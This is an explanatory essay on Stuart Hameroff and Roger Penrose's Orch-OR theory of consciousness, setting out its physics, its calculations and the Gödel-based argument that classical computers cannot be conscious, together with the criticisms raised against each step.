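# Stuart Hameroff's argument that computers cannot be conscious

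## Hameroff and the Orch-OR theory

Stuart Hameroff, an American anesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, holds that silicon computers cannot be conscious, however capable they become. Quantum computers made from organic molecules might be a way to achieve machine consciousness, according to the host's summary of Hameroff's April 2025 interview on the podcast Diamond Mind.

Both judgements rest on orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR, a theory of consciousness that Hameroff developed in the 1990s with the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. According to the theory, a moment of consciousness is a physical event, the collapse of a quantum state, and in the brain these collapses happen in an organised way inside microtubules. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes that help give a cell its shape and move material inside it. A machine that computes with definite bits has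 no such organised collapses, whatever program it runs.

### From cell division to quantum physics

Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, traces his interest in microtubules to the early 1970s, when he was a medical student working in a laboratory and watched them through a microscope as they pulled chromosomes apart in dividing cells. While his colleagues focused on the chromosomes, he wondered what guided the microtubules, and whether a lattice of repeating protein units might process information as a computer does. When he moved to Tucson for an internship, Burnell Brown, who chaired anesthesiology at the university's new medical school, gave him a 1968 paper reporting that anesthetics make microtubules disassemble. Brown advised him to study anesthetics if he wanted to understand consciousness. Anesthetics abolish consciousness while sparing much of the brain's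 other activity, so consciousness may arise in whatever they act on.

Through the 1980s Hameroff worked with engineers and physicists to model microtubules as computers, and in his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* he imagined downloading a mind into arrays of them. At that stage he disagreed with AI researchers about how much computing a brain does, but not yet about whether computing is enough for consciousness. Then someone asked him how this processing would explain love or pain, and he had no answer. The same person sent him to *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), in which Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic that human understanding goes beyond computation, and looked to quantum collapse for its physical source. Penrose had a mechanism but no brain structure to house it, and Hameroff, who had a candidate structure in microtubules but no mechanism, wrote to him. They met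 in Oxford in the autumn of 1992.

In April 1994 Hameroff and several colleagues held the first Tucson conference on consciousness. David Chalmers, then an unknown philosopher, gave the talk there that made the "hard problem" famous. This is the question of why experience accompanies brain activity at all. On a trip to the Grand Canyon after the meeting, Hameroff and Penrose worked out the first numbers for their theory. They published the theory in two 1996 papers, *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules* and *Conscious events as orchestrated space-time selections*.

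Hameroff still runs the meetings, now called The Science of Consciousness Conference. The 2026 programme listed "Can AI be Conscious?" among its themes, next to "Quantum AI" and "Awakening & Enlightenment". Critics have objected to that mix of themes, to his part in the 2004 film *What the Bleep Do We Know!?*, and to his appearance at the 2006 Beyond Belief conference, where the physicist Lawrence Krauss attacked his ideas.

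### Superposition and the measurement problem

In quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things, an electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possible positions or conditions. Schrödinger's equation describes how this state changes smoothly and predictably. But a physicist who measures the electron's position always finds it in one position, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists call this jump from many possibilities to one the collapse, or reduction, of the state.

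But the measuring instrument also consists of atoms, so Schrödinger's equation ought to cover it too. According to the equation, the instrument should join the superposition and show two readings at once. Nothing in the equation produces a jump to a single reading. This is the measurement problem, which Schrödinger illustrated with a cat whose life depends on one quantum event, so that the cat should be both alive and dead until someone opens the box.

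Some early quantum physicists accepted that a conscious observer causes the collapse. Others later denied that collapse happens and held that every possibility becomes real in its own universe. A more down-to-earth answer is decoherence, in which a system loses usable superposition by interacting with its surroundings. In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) regard decoherence as a practical procedure that does not settle what collapse is.

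Penrose proposes objective reduction (OR), in which a superposition collapses by itself, with no observer, once it reaches a threshold set by gravity. In general relativity, mass curves space-time, so a mass in two places at once produces two slightly different curvatures. Penrose argues that this split is unstable and that, past a certain size, one branch survives and the other vanishes. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier proposed a similar gravitational theory. Both theories depart from standard quantum mechanics, and in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose conceded that no experiment had yet been sensitive enough to show whether such collapse occurs.

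Penrose then proposed that each collapse is itself an elementary bit of experience, reversing the older idea that a conscious observer causes collapse. This is a further postulate that does not follow from the physics of gravity, so someone could accept objective reduction as physics and still reject Penrose's claim about experience.

### How a collapse becomes a conscious moment

A microtubule is about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Its wall usually has 13 columns of tubulin, a peanut-shaped protein, and Hameroff estimates that a neuron contains up to a billion tubulins. Neurons do not divide once they have formed, so their microtubules can stay in place indefinitely, while other cells keep dismantling theirs. Each tubulin contains clouds of mobile electrons whose charge or spin can point one of two ways, which Hameroff and Penrose treat as the 0 and 1 of a bit.

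A cycle begins when signals from other neurons reach a neuron's dendrites, its input branches, and set the starting states of the tubulins there. The microtubules then become temporarily isolated from their surroundings. Tubulins enter superpositions of both orientations and become entangled, so they share a single quantum state and together carry out a quantum computation. The superposition grows as more tubulins join, perhaps spreading to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, small channels that directly connect cells. Each shift in an electron cloud also moves nearby atomic nuclei by a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), about the width of a nucleus. This movement matters because nuclei contain nearly all of an atom's mass.

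When enough mass is in two places at once, the whole state collapses. Every tubulin involved ends up in one definite orientation, and the person has one moment of experience. The new pattern of tubulin states influences whether the neuron fires, and so what the person does. Hameroff and Penrose add that the choice among patterns is neither random nor computable, which is how they connect the biology to Penrose's argument from Gödel.

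Hameroff had suggested that proteins attached to the microtubules pass on the effects of incoming signals and tune the quantum states, much as frets tune a guitar string. When Penrose asked what to call the process, Hameroff kept the musical theme and chose "orchestrated." The term now means that the superposed material must carry information and be able to compute with it, and must remain isolated until it reaches the threshold by itself.

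Most superpositions in nature quickly fail the second requirement. A particle in ordinary matter becomes entangled with the atoms around it, and their mass soon brings the combined state to the threshold. The state still collapses, but the random surroundings determine the outcome. Hameroff and Penrose call this a proto-conscious event, one with a trace of experience but no memory or meaning. In *Is your brain really a computer, or is it a quantum orchestra*, Hameroff compares such events to the stray notes of an orchestra warming up. They happen everywhere, so presumably in computer chips too, but on this theory a chip lacks the orchestration.

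This view belongs to a family that philosophers call panprotopsychism, which holds that the basic constituents of the world have properties that fall short of consciousness but make it up when they combine in the right way. Panpsychism goes further and holds that the constituents themselves have simple experiences. Orch-OR is close to panpsychism, since Hameroff and Penrose describe even the random events as a kind of undifferentiated experience. Ma and Wang (2026) point out in their review, *Quantum theories of consciousness*, that the theory still lacks a rule specifying which collapse goes with which experience, for example the redness of red.

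### The threshold in numbers

Penrose's threshold has a simple formula:

τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ (tau) is the average time a superposition lasts before it collapses, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two superposed arrangements of mass. For an object in two places, it is the energy needed to separate two copies of the object from the same position against the gravity between them. A larger E_G means a faster collapse. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a ten-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

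To apply the formula to a brain, they choose a time and calculate the number of tubulins from it. Their best-known choice is 25 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of a 40-hertz gamma rhythm. Gamma rhythms are electrical brain oscillations that Hameroff considers the best measurable sign of consciousness. Dividing ħ by 0.025 seconds gives an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

The next step is to find how much of this one tubulin supplies. Hameroff and Penrose, in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, tried three ways of picturing a displaced tubulin: as smooth spheres of protein, as a collection of atomic nuclei, and as separate protons and neutrons. They kept the nuclei, because that picture yields the most energy and so needs the fewest tubulins. For one carbon nucleus shifted clear of its original position the energy is Gm²/a, where G is Newton's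 gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius. With their rounding this comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A tubulin weighs as much as some 9,000 carbon nuclei, so it contributes roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴³ joules, and 4 × 10⁻³³ divided by that is 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. (Without the rounding the answer is about twice as large, a small matter in a sum this rough.)

Ma and Wang give 25 milliseconds as the theory's original timing, and Hameroff remembers it as the figure from the Grand Canyon trip. However, the 1996 paper uses 500 milliseconds in its example and mentions 25 milliseconds as an alternative. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet had linked a 500-millisecond delay to the shift from unconscious to conscious processing. At 500 milliseconds, the theory requires 10⁹ tubulins.

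The number of neurons that 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins represent depends on how many tubulins each neuron has and what share of them take part. If each neuron has 10⁹ tubulins and all of them take part, 20 neurons are enough. Hameroff and Penrose assume in their 2014 review that only 0.1 percent take part, which raises the number to 20,000. The 1996 paper used 10⁷ tubulins per neuron, which would give 2,000 neurons if every tubulin took part. Ma and Wang speak of "a few thousand neurons' worth" without giving the assumption behind it.

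Hameroff was pleased with 20,000 because neuroscientists had independently estimated that conscious activity involves groups of tens of thousands of neurons. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1996 paper also reached a suitable number, 10,000 neurons, using a time twenty times longer, a hundredth as many tubulins per neuron and a participating share of tubulins of 1 percent. Hameroff says the 0.1 percent share came from an analogy with superconductors. Since nobody has measured this share in neurons, it can be chosen to give a plausible total from quite different starting points.

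### Faster collapses and slower beats

Twenty-five milliseconds is a very long time for a superposition to survive in warm, wet tissue, as critics pointed out from the start. In a 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose drastically shortened the time, drawing on reports from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan of microtubule resonances at around 10 megahertz. One cycle at that frequency takes 10⁻⁷ seconds, though 10⁻⁸ appears in several places in the review.

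Because τ multiplied by E_G always equals roughly ħ, a collapse that comes 250,000 times sooner needs 250,000 times the energy. Gravity between such small masses is so weak that, if the size of each displacement is fixed, the only way to increase the energy is to put more tubulins into the superposition.

| Time to collapse (τ) | Energy required (E_G) | Tubulins in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules | about 10⁹ |
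| 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10⁻³³ joules | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ seconds | 10⁻²⁷ joules | about 10¹⁵ |

The last figure is from Ma and Wang, who estimate that it is one ten-thousandth of all the tubulins in the brain. Scaling directly from the row above would give 5 × 10¹⁵. Hameroff and Penrose, who call their own numbers extremely rough, also say that E_G should grow with the square of the mass if all the mass moves coherently, so far fewer extra tubulins would be needed. Still, if 0.1 percent of tubulins take part, 10¹⁵ of them means a billion neurons, about one percent of the brain, and the encouraging match with groups of tens of thousands of neurons no longer holds.

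Ten million collapses a second also seem far too fast for the brain rhythms that the theory set out to explain. Hameroff and Penrose propose that these slower rhythms arise as beats. Two tuning forks of slightly different pitch produce a sound that swells and fades at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. If some microtubule states oscillate at 10.000000 megahertz and others at 10.000040, the difference is 40 hertz, the frequency of the gamma rhythm. Beats also fix a flaw in the older scheme. The time τ is only an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so collapses spaced by τ would come at irregular intervals and seemed unable to keep up a steady 40-hertz rhythm.

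To get beats out of collapse, Hameroff and Penrose had to extend Penrose's rule. Under the original rule, a superposition would collapse to leave the mass in one place or the other. Under the extended rule, which they present as tentative, a superposition of two states with slightly different energies collapses into a regular oscillation at the difference frequency. This requires great precision, since a drift of four parts in ten million in one of the two frequencies would change the beat by a tenth. The extension also makes the theory's central claim less clear. In the 1996 theory, each orchestrated collapse was one conscious moment. In the 2014 review, the collapses may occur at megahertz rates while the beats "constitute conscious moments". That puts about 250,000 collapses in each moment and leaves it unclear whether any single collapse is an experience.

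## The argument that computation cannot produce consciousness

The case against conscious computers that follows from Orch-OR has four premises:

1. Conscious understanding is non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure that a computer could run can reproduce it.
2. The only place in physics for a non-computable process is objective reduction (OR).
3. OR events are experiences.
4. Organised OR, the kind that amounts to consciousness, needs a large shared superposition, and a classical computer running a program does not have one.

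It follows that no such computer is conscious, whatever program it runs.

Premises 1 to 3 come from Penrose. Premise 4 is joint work because it combines Penrose's threshold for collapse with Hameroff's account of how a cell organises the superposition.

### Gödel's theorem and human understanding

If a program prints only true statements of arithmetic, there is at least one truth it never prints. An example is the sentence "This program will never print this sentence." If the program printed it, the sentence would be false. So the program never prints it, which makes the sentence true.

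Arithmetic has no words for programs or sentences, but in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to turn claims about which formulas have proofs into claims about numbers, by giving every formula a code number. If the sign 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 2, for example, then 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. For any fixed set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, Gödel could write a true sentence that in effect means "this sentence has no proof in the system". This is now called the system's Gödel sentence. Adding it as a new axiom only gives a larger system with a new Gödel sentence. Gödel also proved that no such system can prove its own consistency.

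Penrose applies this to mathematicians. Suppose that a program, F, produces every arithmetical truth a mathematician can recognise. If she can see that F is sound, she can also see that F's Gödel sentence is true. But F cannot produce that sentence, so it does not produce everything she can recognise. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not work by any procedure they could know to be sound, and he thinks the best explanation is that their insight is not a procedure at all. The philosopher John Lucas had made a similar argument in 1961. Penrose then extends the conclusion from mathematics to conscious understanding in general.

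Hameroff retold this step to Tam Hunt in April 2025, in *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*. In his version, theorems cannot prove themselves, so a mathematician has to judge them from outside, and understanding likewise needs something outside the brain's classical workings. This is looser than Gödel's result that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which does not prevent a computer from checking a proof.

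Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument reject it, usually because of the clause "if she can see that F is reliable". Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A computer running F can prove this conditional too. The mathematician can establish the Gödel sentence itself, which F cannot prove, only if she also knows that F is consistent, and a program that captured all her mathematical judgement might be far too complicated for her to know whether it is consistent.

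The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), put the point to Penrose at a symposium. Aaronson is very confident that the standard axioms for whole numbers are consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him as well. But he has no idea whether they stay consistent when someone adds one of the strongest known axioms about infinite sets. He forms these opinions by trial and error, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a program from doing the same. Alan Turing gave much the same answer in his 1950 paper on the Turing test. Penrose replies that individual mistakes do not matter, because mathematicians can correct them and the argument concerns truths that are beyond doubt once understood. But correcting mistakes is also a process, and Penrose would have to show that no program could carry it out.

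Penrose's 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* gives a further Gödel argument, which most critics had ignored and which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting. The mathematician supposes that she is F. She trusts her own reasoning, so she accepts that F is sound, and that it remains sound with "I am F" added as an assumption. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. The system cannot prove that sentence, but she reached it by reasoning the system is supposed to capture. Penrose takes the contradiction to show that she is not F. She no longer has to inspect F from outside, but she must still be certain that her own reasoning is sound, and she could give up that certainty instead of concluding that she is not F.

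Aaronson reports that at the 2016 symposium, Penrose set Gödel aside and argued from evolution. He said a special algorithm for finding mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger, so natural selection must have produced a general capacity for understanding, which he holds to be non-algorithmic. Aaronson replied that arguments of the form "this could not have evolved" have a poor record in biology. Whether the capacity is non-algorithmic is also the point in dispute, since a general capacity to learn could itself be an algorithm.

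### The exchange with Grush and Churchland

In *Gaps in Penrose's Toilings* (1995), the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked both the logic and the biology of the theory. They disputed its use of Gödel's theorem and pointed to colchicine, a drug for gout. The white blood cells that cause the pain move by taking their microtubules apart and rebuilding them, and colchicine stops the rebuilding. Patients who take it stay conscious, so Grush and Churchland concluded that microtubules cannot be essential to consciousness.

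Penrose and Hameroff replied in *What "Gaps"?*, calling the critique "highly misleading" and partly wrong on the facts. Penrose addressed the logic and physics, and Hameroff addressed the biology. They gave a good answer to the colchicine objection, pointing out that the drug does not pass from the blood into the brain and that neurons do not keep rebuilding their microtubules. In their 2014 review, they added that colchicine infused directly into animals' brains causes severe impairment and apparent loss of consciousness. This is weak evidence for their theory, because neurons also need microtubules for support and transport, so disabling them would do damage under any theory of consciousness. The biology also has no bearing on whether a mathematician can know that her own reasoning is consistent.

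### What AI proofs show about the premise

AI systems now prove major open theorems. For example, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

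A classical computer can do mathematics that experts regard as inventive, so such work does not require non-computable insight. Gödel's theorem never ruled out such work by a computer, because a proof that Lean accepts is a derivation from fixed axioms by fixed rules, which a program can produce. Penrose's claim is about truths that a given set of rules cannot prove, so a proof within those rules cannot refute it. The proof also does not show whether the model understood or felt anything.

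The case does make premise 1 harder to defend. Penrose holds that computers cannot even simulate some effects of understanding on outward behaviour. He therefore needs an example of a mathematical task that people perform reliably and computers cannot, and the most impressive candidates are disappearing. His defenders could reply that a computer merely outputs the right symbols, while a person sees the truth. Aaronson anticipated this reply. He asks why an argument that appeals to what seeing the truth is like needs to mention axioms at all, when the taste of a fresh strawberry would do as well.

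### From non-computable physics to feeling

Even if premise 1 were secure, it would not identify the non-computable process in nature. Penrose looks for it by elimination, arguing that the established laws of physics are computable except for the randomness of ordinary quantum collapse, and that a random choice is not understanding. He concludes that the process must lie where physics is incomplete and must operate at a scale that matters in brains. Hameroff and Penrose call the incompleteness of quantum theory "the only serious possibility".

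Collapse is not obviously the only source of non-computability. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines, cites a proof by Pour-El and Richards that some differential equations have exact solutions that no digital computer can compute, whether or not collapse occurs. The measurement problem can also be resolved without collapse. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (Allori and Bricmont, 2025) defends a theory that makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, but in which particles always have definite positions and the quantum state never collapses, so OR does not exist if the theory is right.

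A bigger problem is that nobody has formulated the non-computable part. Penrose's formula gives the average time before a collapse but not its outcome. Hameroff and Penrose say only that the outcome could follow "some non-computational new physics". An experiment could therefore confirm that gravity causes collapse and still find that the outcomes are perfectly random. Hameroff is more willing than Penrose to speculate about what influences the outcome. He told Hunt that Platonic values embedded in the universe do, and compared them to divine guidance or the way of the Tao, terms that Penrose dislikes.

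Premise 3 adds experience, which is separate from non-computability. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A device that always gave the right answer would do something non-computable, but Aaronson finds such a device just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer, and does not see how this hardware upgrade would make consciousness less mysterious.

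Orch-OR also allows experience without non-computability. Hameroff and Penrose attribute a trace of experience to random, unorganised collapses, which they say involve no non-computable influence. They also speculate that animals with about 300 neurons had slow conscious moments some 540 million years ago, long before genuine understanding evolved. So on their account there can be feeling without the understanding from which Penrose argued. Hameroff told Hunt that Penrose linked collapse to experience because it was the only place in physics where something outside the classical system could have an influence. That reason shows at most that collapse is a possible source of experience.

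Critics say that a collapse is no easier to connect with feeling than a neuron firing. Allori and Bricmont argue that even if Penrose were right about non-computable thought, the problem of consciousness would remain, which is how to get from an objective description of the world to subjective sensations. Quantum mechanics belongs entirely to the objective description, so even a complete account of a collapse in a microtubule would describe only masses and times.

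In the 2025 interview, Hunt said he could not see how voltages that trigger chemical signals, which trigger more voltages, could produce anything like experience. Hameroff agreed, but conceded that someone could also ask him how quantum collapse produces feelings. He answered that collapse, in Penrose's version, is intrinsic to the universe, and that if consciousness is fundamental, like mass, spin or charge, it must have some connection to basic physics.

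This answer is respectable, since physicists do not explain charge in terms of anything deeper either. But it is a postulate rather than an explanation, and defenders of conscious computers can make postulates too. Campero and colleagues note Chalmers's argument that even if consciousness is something beyond the physical world, a law of nature might attach it to the right computational organisation. Calling experience basic therefore does not settle whether it accompanies collapse or computation.

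A better reason for Hameroff to prefer collapse is that it is a definite physical event, while what a device computes can depend on how people interpret it. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that outputs five volts only when both of its inputs are at five volts. If five volts stands for 1, the circuit computes "and". If zero volts stands for 1, the same circuit computes "or". If objective reduction is real, whether a superposition has collapsed does not depend on this kind of choice. Chalmers and others reply that a system's causal structure determines which computation it carries out, and the question remains open.

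Patricia Churchland doubts that the puzzle calls for new physics. In Hameroff, Penrose and Churchland's *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* (1996), she pointed out that scientists also can't fully explain how people recall the punch line of a joke, or how typing becomes automatic. She praised the theory's boldness but put her own hopes in cognitive neuroscience. Hameroff called her position "neuralism" in a later reply, *More neural than thou*. He and Penrose object that nobody has said how complex neural activity must be before it becomes conscious, whereas their formula gives a threshold. This makes their theory more precise, but the formula gives the threshold for collapse, which is also the threshold for consciousness only if premise 3 is true.

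### Why collapses in a chip do not count

Hameroff denies only that a chip contains organised consciousness. He cannot say that it contains no trace of experience, because objective reduction (OR), if it happens at all, happens in silicon too. On his account, the collapses in a chip are proto-conscious events whose outcomes depend on the random surroundings, and the program does not organise them. The collapses do not affect the program either, because engineers design circuits so that small physical variations do not change a 0 into a 1.

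A superposition that becomes entangled with its surroundings can also involve a great deal of matter, so size alone does not explain the difference between a brain and a chip. In Orch-OR, the collapsing state must also carry information and compute with it, so computation is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

Hameroff and Penrose appeal to the unity of experience to argue that the organisation must be that of a single quantum state. Different regions of the brain process the colour, shape and sound of a thing at slightly different times, yet a person experiences them together. Entangled tubulins share one state and collapse in one event, which might account for this. The bits in a classical computer affect one another but have separate physical states. The argument assumes that a unified experience requires a unified physical state, which nobody has established.

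### Consciousness as a cause of action

Hameroff also wants consciousness to cause behaviour, which he thinks it could not do if brains were purely algorithmic. This affects his view of zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. He once thought that someone with normal synapses but no quantum activity in the microtubules could be a zombie. He told Hunt that he had changed his mind, because a being without feelings would have no motive to do anything. This fits badly with his confidence that computers cannot be conscious, because if behaviour like ours requires feelings, then a machine that behaves like us gives us a reason to think it has them. Hameroff makes zombies possible again when he allows that a being without feelings could perhaps be programmed to act as we do, though he says it "seems like a lot of trouble".

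The timing of brain activity creates another difficulty. Activity that accompanies conscious perception often appears several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, but people in conversation or sport respond sooner. Many neuroscientists infer that the response is unconscious and that the feeling of control comes afterwards. In the 1970s Benjamin Libet found that patients who were awake during brain surgery needed up to 500 milliseconds of brain activity to perceive a stimulus consciously, yet seemed to be aware of it after only 30. He proposed that the brain refers the experience back to the earlier time.

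Penrose suggested that this backward referral might be physically real. Entangled particles show correlations that do not fit ordinary cause and effect, and he says the influence between them can run in either direction in time. Hameroff and Penrose propose that a conscious moment could therefore spread over 500 milliseconds or more, so that it occurs early enough to affect what the person does and would provide "a semblance of free will". As possible evidence, they cite recordings from awake animals in which the voltage at which a neuron fires varies from one spike to the next.

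That variation could have many causes. The physics also gives the argument less support than it seems to. Hameroff and Penrose accept that entanglement alone cannot carry ordinary information into the past, but they hope it can do more when combined with ordinary signals, as in quantum teleportation, which transfers a quantum state from one place to another. However, the receiver in teleportation has to wait for an ordinary message before using the state, so teleportation does not let a later decision direct an earlier movement. Libet's result may only mean that the brain assigns an early time to an experience it produces late.

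Freedom from determinism would also not give a person control. Allori and Bricmont imagine laws under which a writer has a 40 percent chance of typing one sentence and a 60 percent chance of typing another. The future is open, but the writer does not control which sentence appears. Hameroff would answer that conscious choices are neither random nor algorithmic, but a non-computable law would still be a law, and the writer would have no more control over it. Some philosophers count an action as free if it comes from the person's own desires and beliefs, a kind of freedom that does not require quantum physics.

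*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) raises a different problem for quantum accounts of choice. It defines an agent as something that can build a model of its world, use the model to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus considers the same weather and timetable for each option, which requires copies of the model. But quantum mechanics forbids exact copying of an unknown quantum state, and imperfect copying does not help much. On a scale where a perfect copy scores 1 and a random state averages 1/2, the best general method makes two copies that score 5/6, and the score falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. Even unlimited perfect copies would not be enough, because under the equations of quantum mechanics a system without collapse cannot compare the results and reliably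 select the best action.

This does not refute Orch-OR, which includes collapses and alternates phases of isolated quantum computing with phases of ordinary interaction. But Adlam and colleagues press its defenders to say in which phase deliberation takes place. If it takes place in the quantum phase, the system must already have a record of which set of alternatives its information is encoded in, or it cannot copy its model. If it has that record and handles the information accordingly, it is doing what a classical computer could do, and the quantum part seems redundant. If deliberation is classical and only consciousness is quantum, the content of an experience has to reach memory and decision-making. The state left behind by a collapse may not carry that content, since different experiences could leave the same state. The classical option is probably the easiest for Hameroff to accept,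 but it means a classical computer can deliberate, so he can no longer treat deliberation as a sign of consciousness.

### Whether the conclusion survives without Gödel

As worded, premise 3 is too weak for the conclusion. Even if every OR event is an experience, experiences could also arise in other ways, including through computation. Hameroff needs the stronger claim that conscious experience consists only of organised OR events. That claim and premise 4 are enough to rule out conscious classical computers without using Gödel's theorem. Premises 1 and 2 are Penrose's reasons for thinking that computation leaves something out and that collapse supplies it.

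Premise 1, that conscious understanding is non-computable, would by itself imply that no classical computer has such understanding, whatever its physical source. This would not rule out all consciousness in classical computers, since a computer that understood nothing might still feel pain.

The argument therefore remains valid without the Gödel step, but it is no longer a logical proof of impossibility. Campero and colleagues similarly put the Gödel objection in their strongest class, of objections that would make digital consciousness strictly impossible, and the quantum objection in their weakest, which leaves digital consciousness open. They would probably move the quantum objection to the strongest class if quantum computation does not count as digital. Hameroff's version belongs in the strongest class because he requires a physical collapse that no classical program can supply. It is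 then a hypothesis about what experience physically is, and he has to support it with evidence from brains, especially the way anesthetics remove consciousness.

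## What the argument says about uploads, language models and quantum computers

Hameroff often claims both that AI researchers badly underestimate how much computing a brain does and that no amount of computing is enough for consciousness. The first claim implies that conscious computers will take longer to build, but the second implies that no classical computer will ever be conscious.

### How much computing a brain does

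The first claim came from models of microtubules as cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of units that update together at regular ticks, each according to the states of its neighbours. Simple rules can produce patterns that travel, collide and carry out calculations. In Hameroff's models, the grid was the wall of a microtubule and the units were tubulins. At each tick, the forces from neighbouring tubulins determined which of two ways a tubulin's charge pointed. Hameroff based the ticks on the physicist Herbert Fröhlich's argument that uneven charges in a regular structure would oscillate in step.

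AI researchers at the time estimated the brain's capacity by treating each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, as a switch. Hameroff counted tubulins instead:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 10² switches per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁹ tubulins × 10⁷ switches per second = 10²⁷ operations per second

The second total is 10¹¹ times the first, or between 36 and 37 doublings of computing power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity (a predicted time when machines overtake human intelligence), has said that computing power grew a billionfold in 25 years, or one doubling every ten months. He expected a single computer to match the brain by about 2029, according to press reports that Andy Ross collected in *Singularity Summit 2009*. At Kurzweil's rate, Hameroff's correction moves the date to about 2060. If computing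 power doubles every two years, the correction adds 73 years. At either rate, the correction only delays the date, and the automata were themselves programs that ran on ordinary computers.

Hameroff has changed his inputs. In an August 2009 post for the Lifeboat Foundation's *A lifeboat for consciousness*, he recalled the original figures and cut them a hundredfold because newer evidence pointed to slower switching. He used a third set in an interview with Tsakiris, *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*.

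| Version | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s, as recalled in 2009 | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Lifeboat Foundation post, 2009 | 10⁷ | 10⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Interview with Tsakiris | 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 2014 and later | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10²⁷ |

The first and last rows agree only because the number of tubulins went up by as much as the switching speed had come down.

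Heat is a problem for all of these totals. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If each of 10²⁷ operations a second erased a bit, the brain would give off three megawatts, but it runs on about 20 watts. Quantum computing can in principle avoid most of this heat, and Hameroff stresses that quantum processes need little energy, but the automata of the 1980s were classical.

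As evidence that cells compute without synapses, Hameroff often cites the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims, avoids predators, and finds food and mates. He told AI researchers to simulate one before worrying about a brain. The paramecium's behavior shows that a cell is more than a switch, but not that microtubules do the computing or that a neuron in a network still uses the same mechanisms as a free-living cell.

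### The Singularity Summit and the dispute with Kurzweil

Hameroff presented his case to opponents more than once. He gave a talk at Google's headquarters subtitled "Why 'The Singularity' Is Bogus", which The Daily Grail's *The Skunk at an Atheist Convention* describes as rather technical. On 3 October 2009 he presented "Neural substrates of consciousness and the 'conscious pilot' model" to several hundred people at the Singularity Summit in New York.

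Hameroff's "conscious pilot" is the idea that consciousness moves around the brain. Someone daydreaming on a familiar drive to work steers safely without being conscious of the traffic, until a horn sounds and consciousness returns to the driving. Hameroff proposes that gap junctions, the small channels between cells, open and close to join the dendrites of different neurons into a temporary zone, where the neurons oscillate together at gamma frequencies. He compares the zone to a set of hotel rooms joined by open doors, which can take almost any shape and shift through the building. In his account, processing that had been automatic becomes conscious wherever the zone goes.

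This model does not by itself rule out conscious computers, since a programmer could write software in which a zone of coordinated activity moves through a network. Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, compares the pilot to AI designs in which "bubbles of awareness" behave similarly. Hameroff needs Orch-OR to explain why the zone in the brain is conscious and the one in the software is not.

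The talk went badly, according to the live blog of The New Atlantis (2009), a journal unsympathetic to the Singularity movement. Hameroff rushed through unexplained jargon, put the brain's capacity at 10²⁵ operations per second, showed a clip from Steven Spielberg's film *AI* and ran out of time. The host cut off his answer to the only question. The blogger also objected to the figure, with good reason, because an "operation" is not a fixed unit even for computers. One machine may do in one step what takes another machine thousands. The objection is stronger for tubulins, because nobody has shown that a change in one of them does a step of useful work.

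Kurzweil closed the day by responding to the other speakers. According to a second post in The New Atlantis (2009), he said that a machine could pass the Turing test without quantum computing. To pass, a machine has to converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person. He also doubted that quantum phenomena play any part in the brain's processes. He then asked whether they might still be necessary for consciousness, and gave an answer the blogger found rambling. Kurzweil and Hameroff met again in 2013 at GF2045, a futurist conference, where, as Danaylov recalls, the usually mild Kurzweil went out of his way to call Orch-OR totally wrong.

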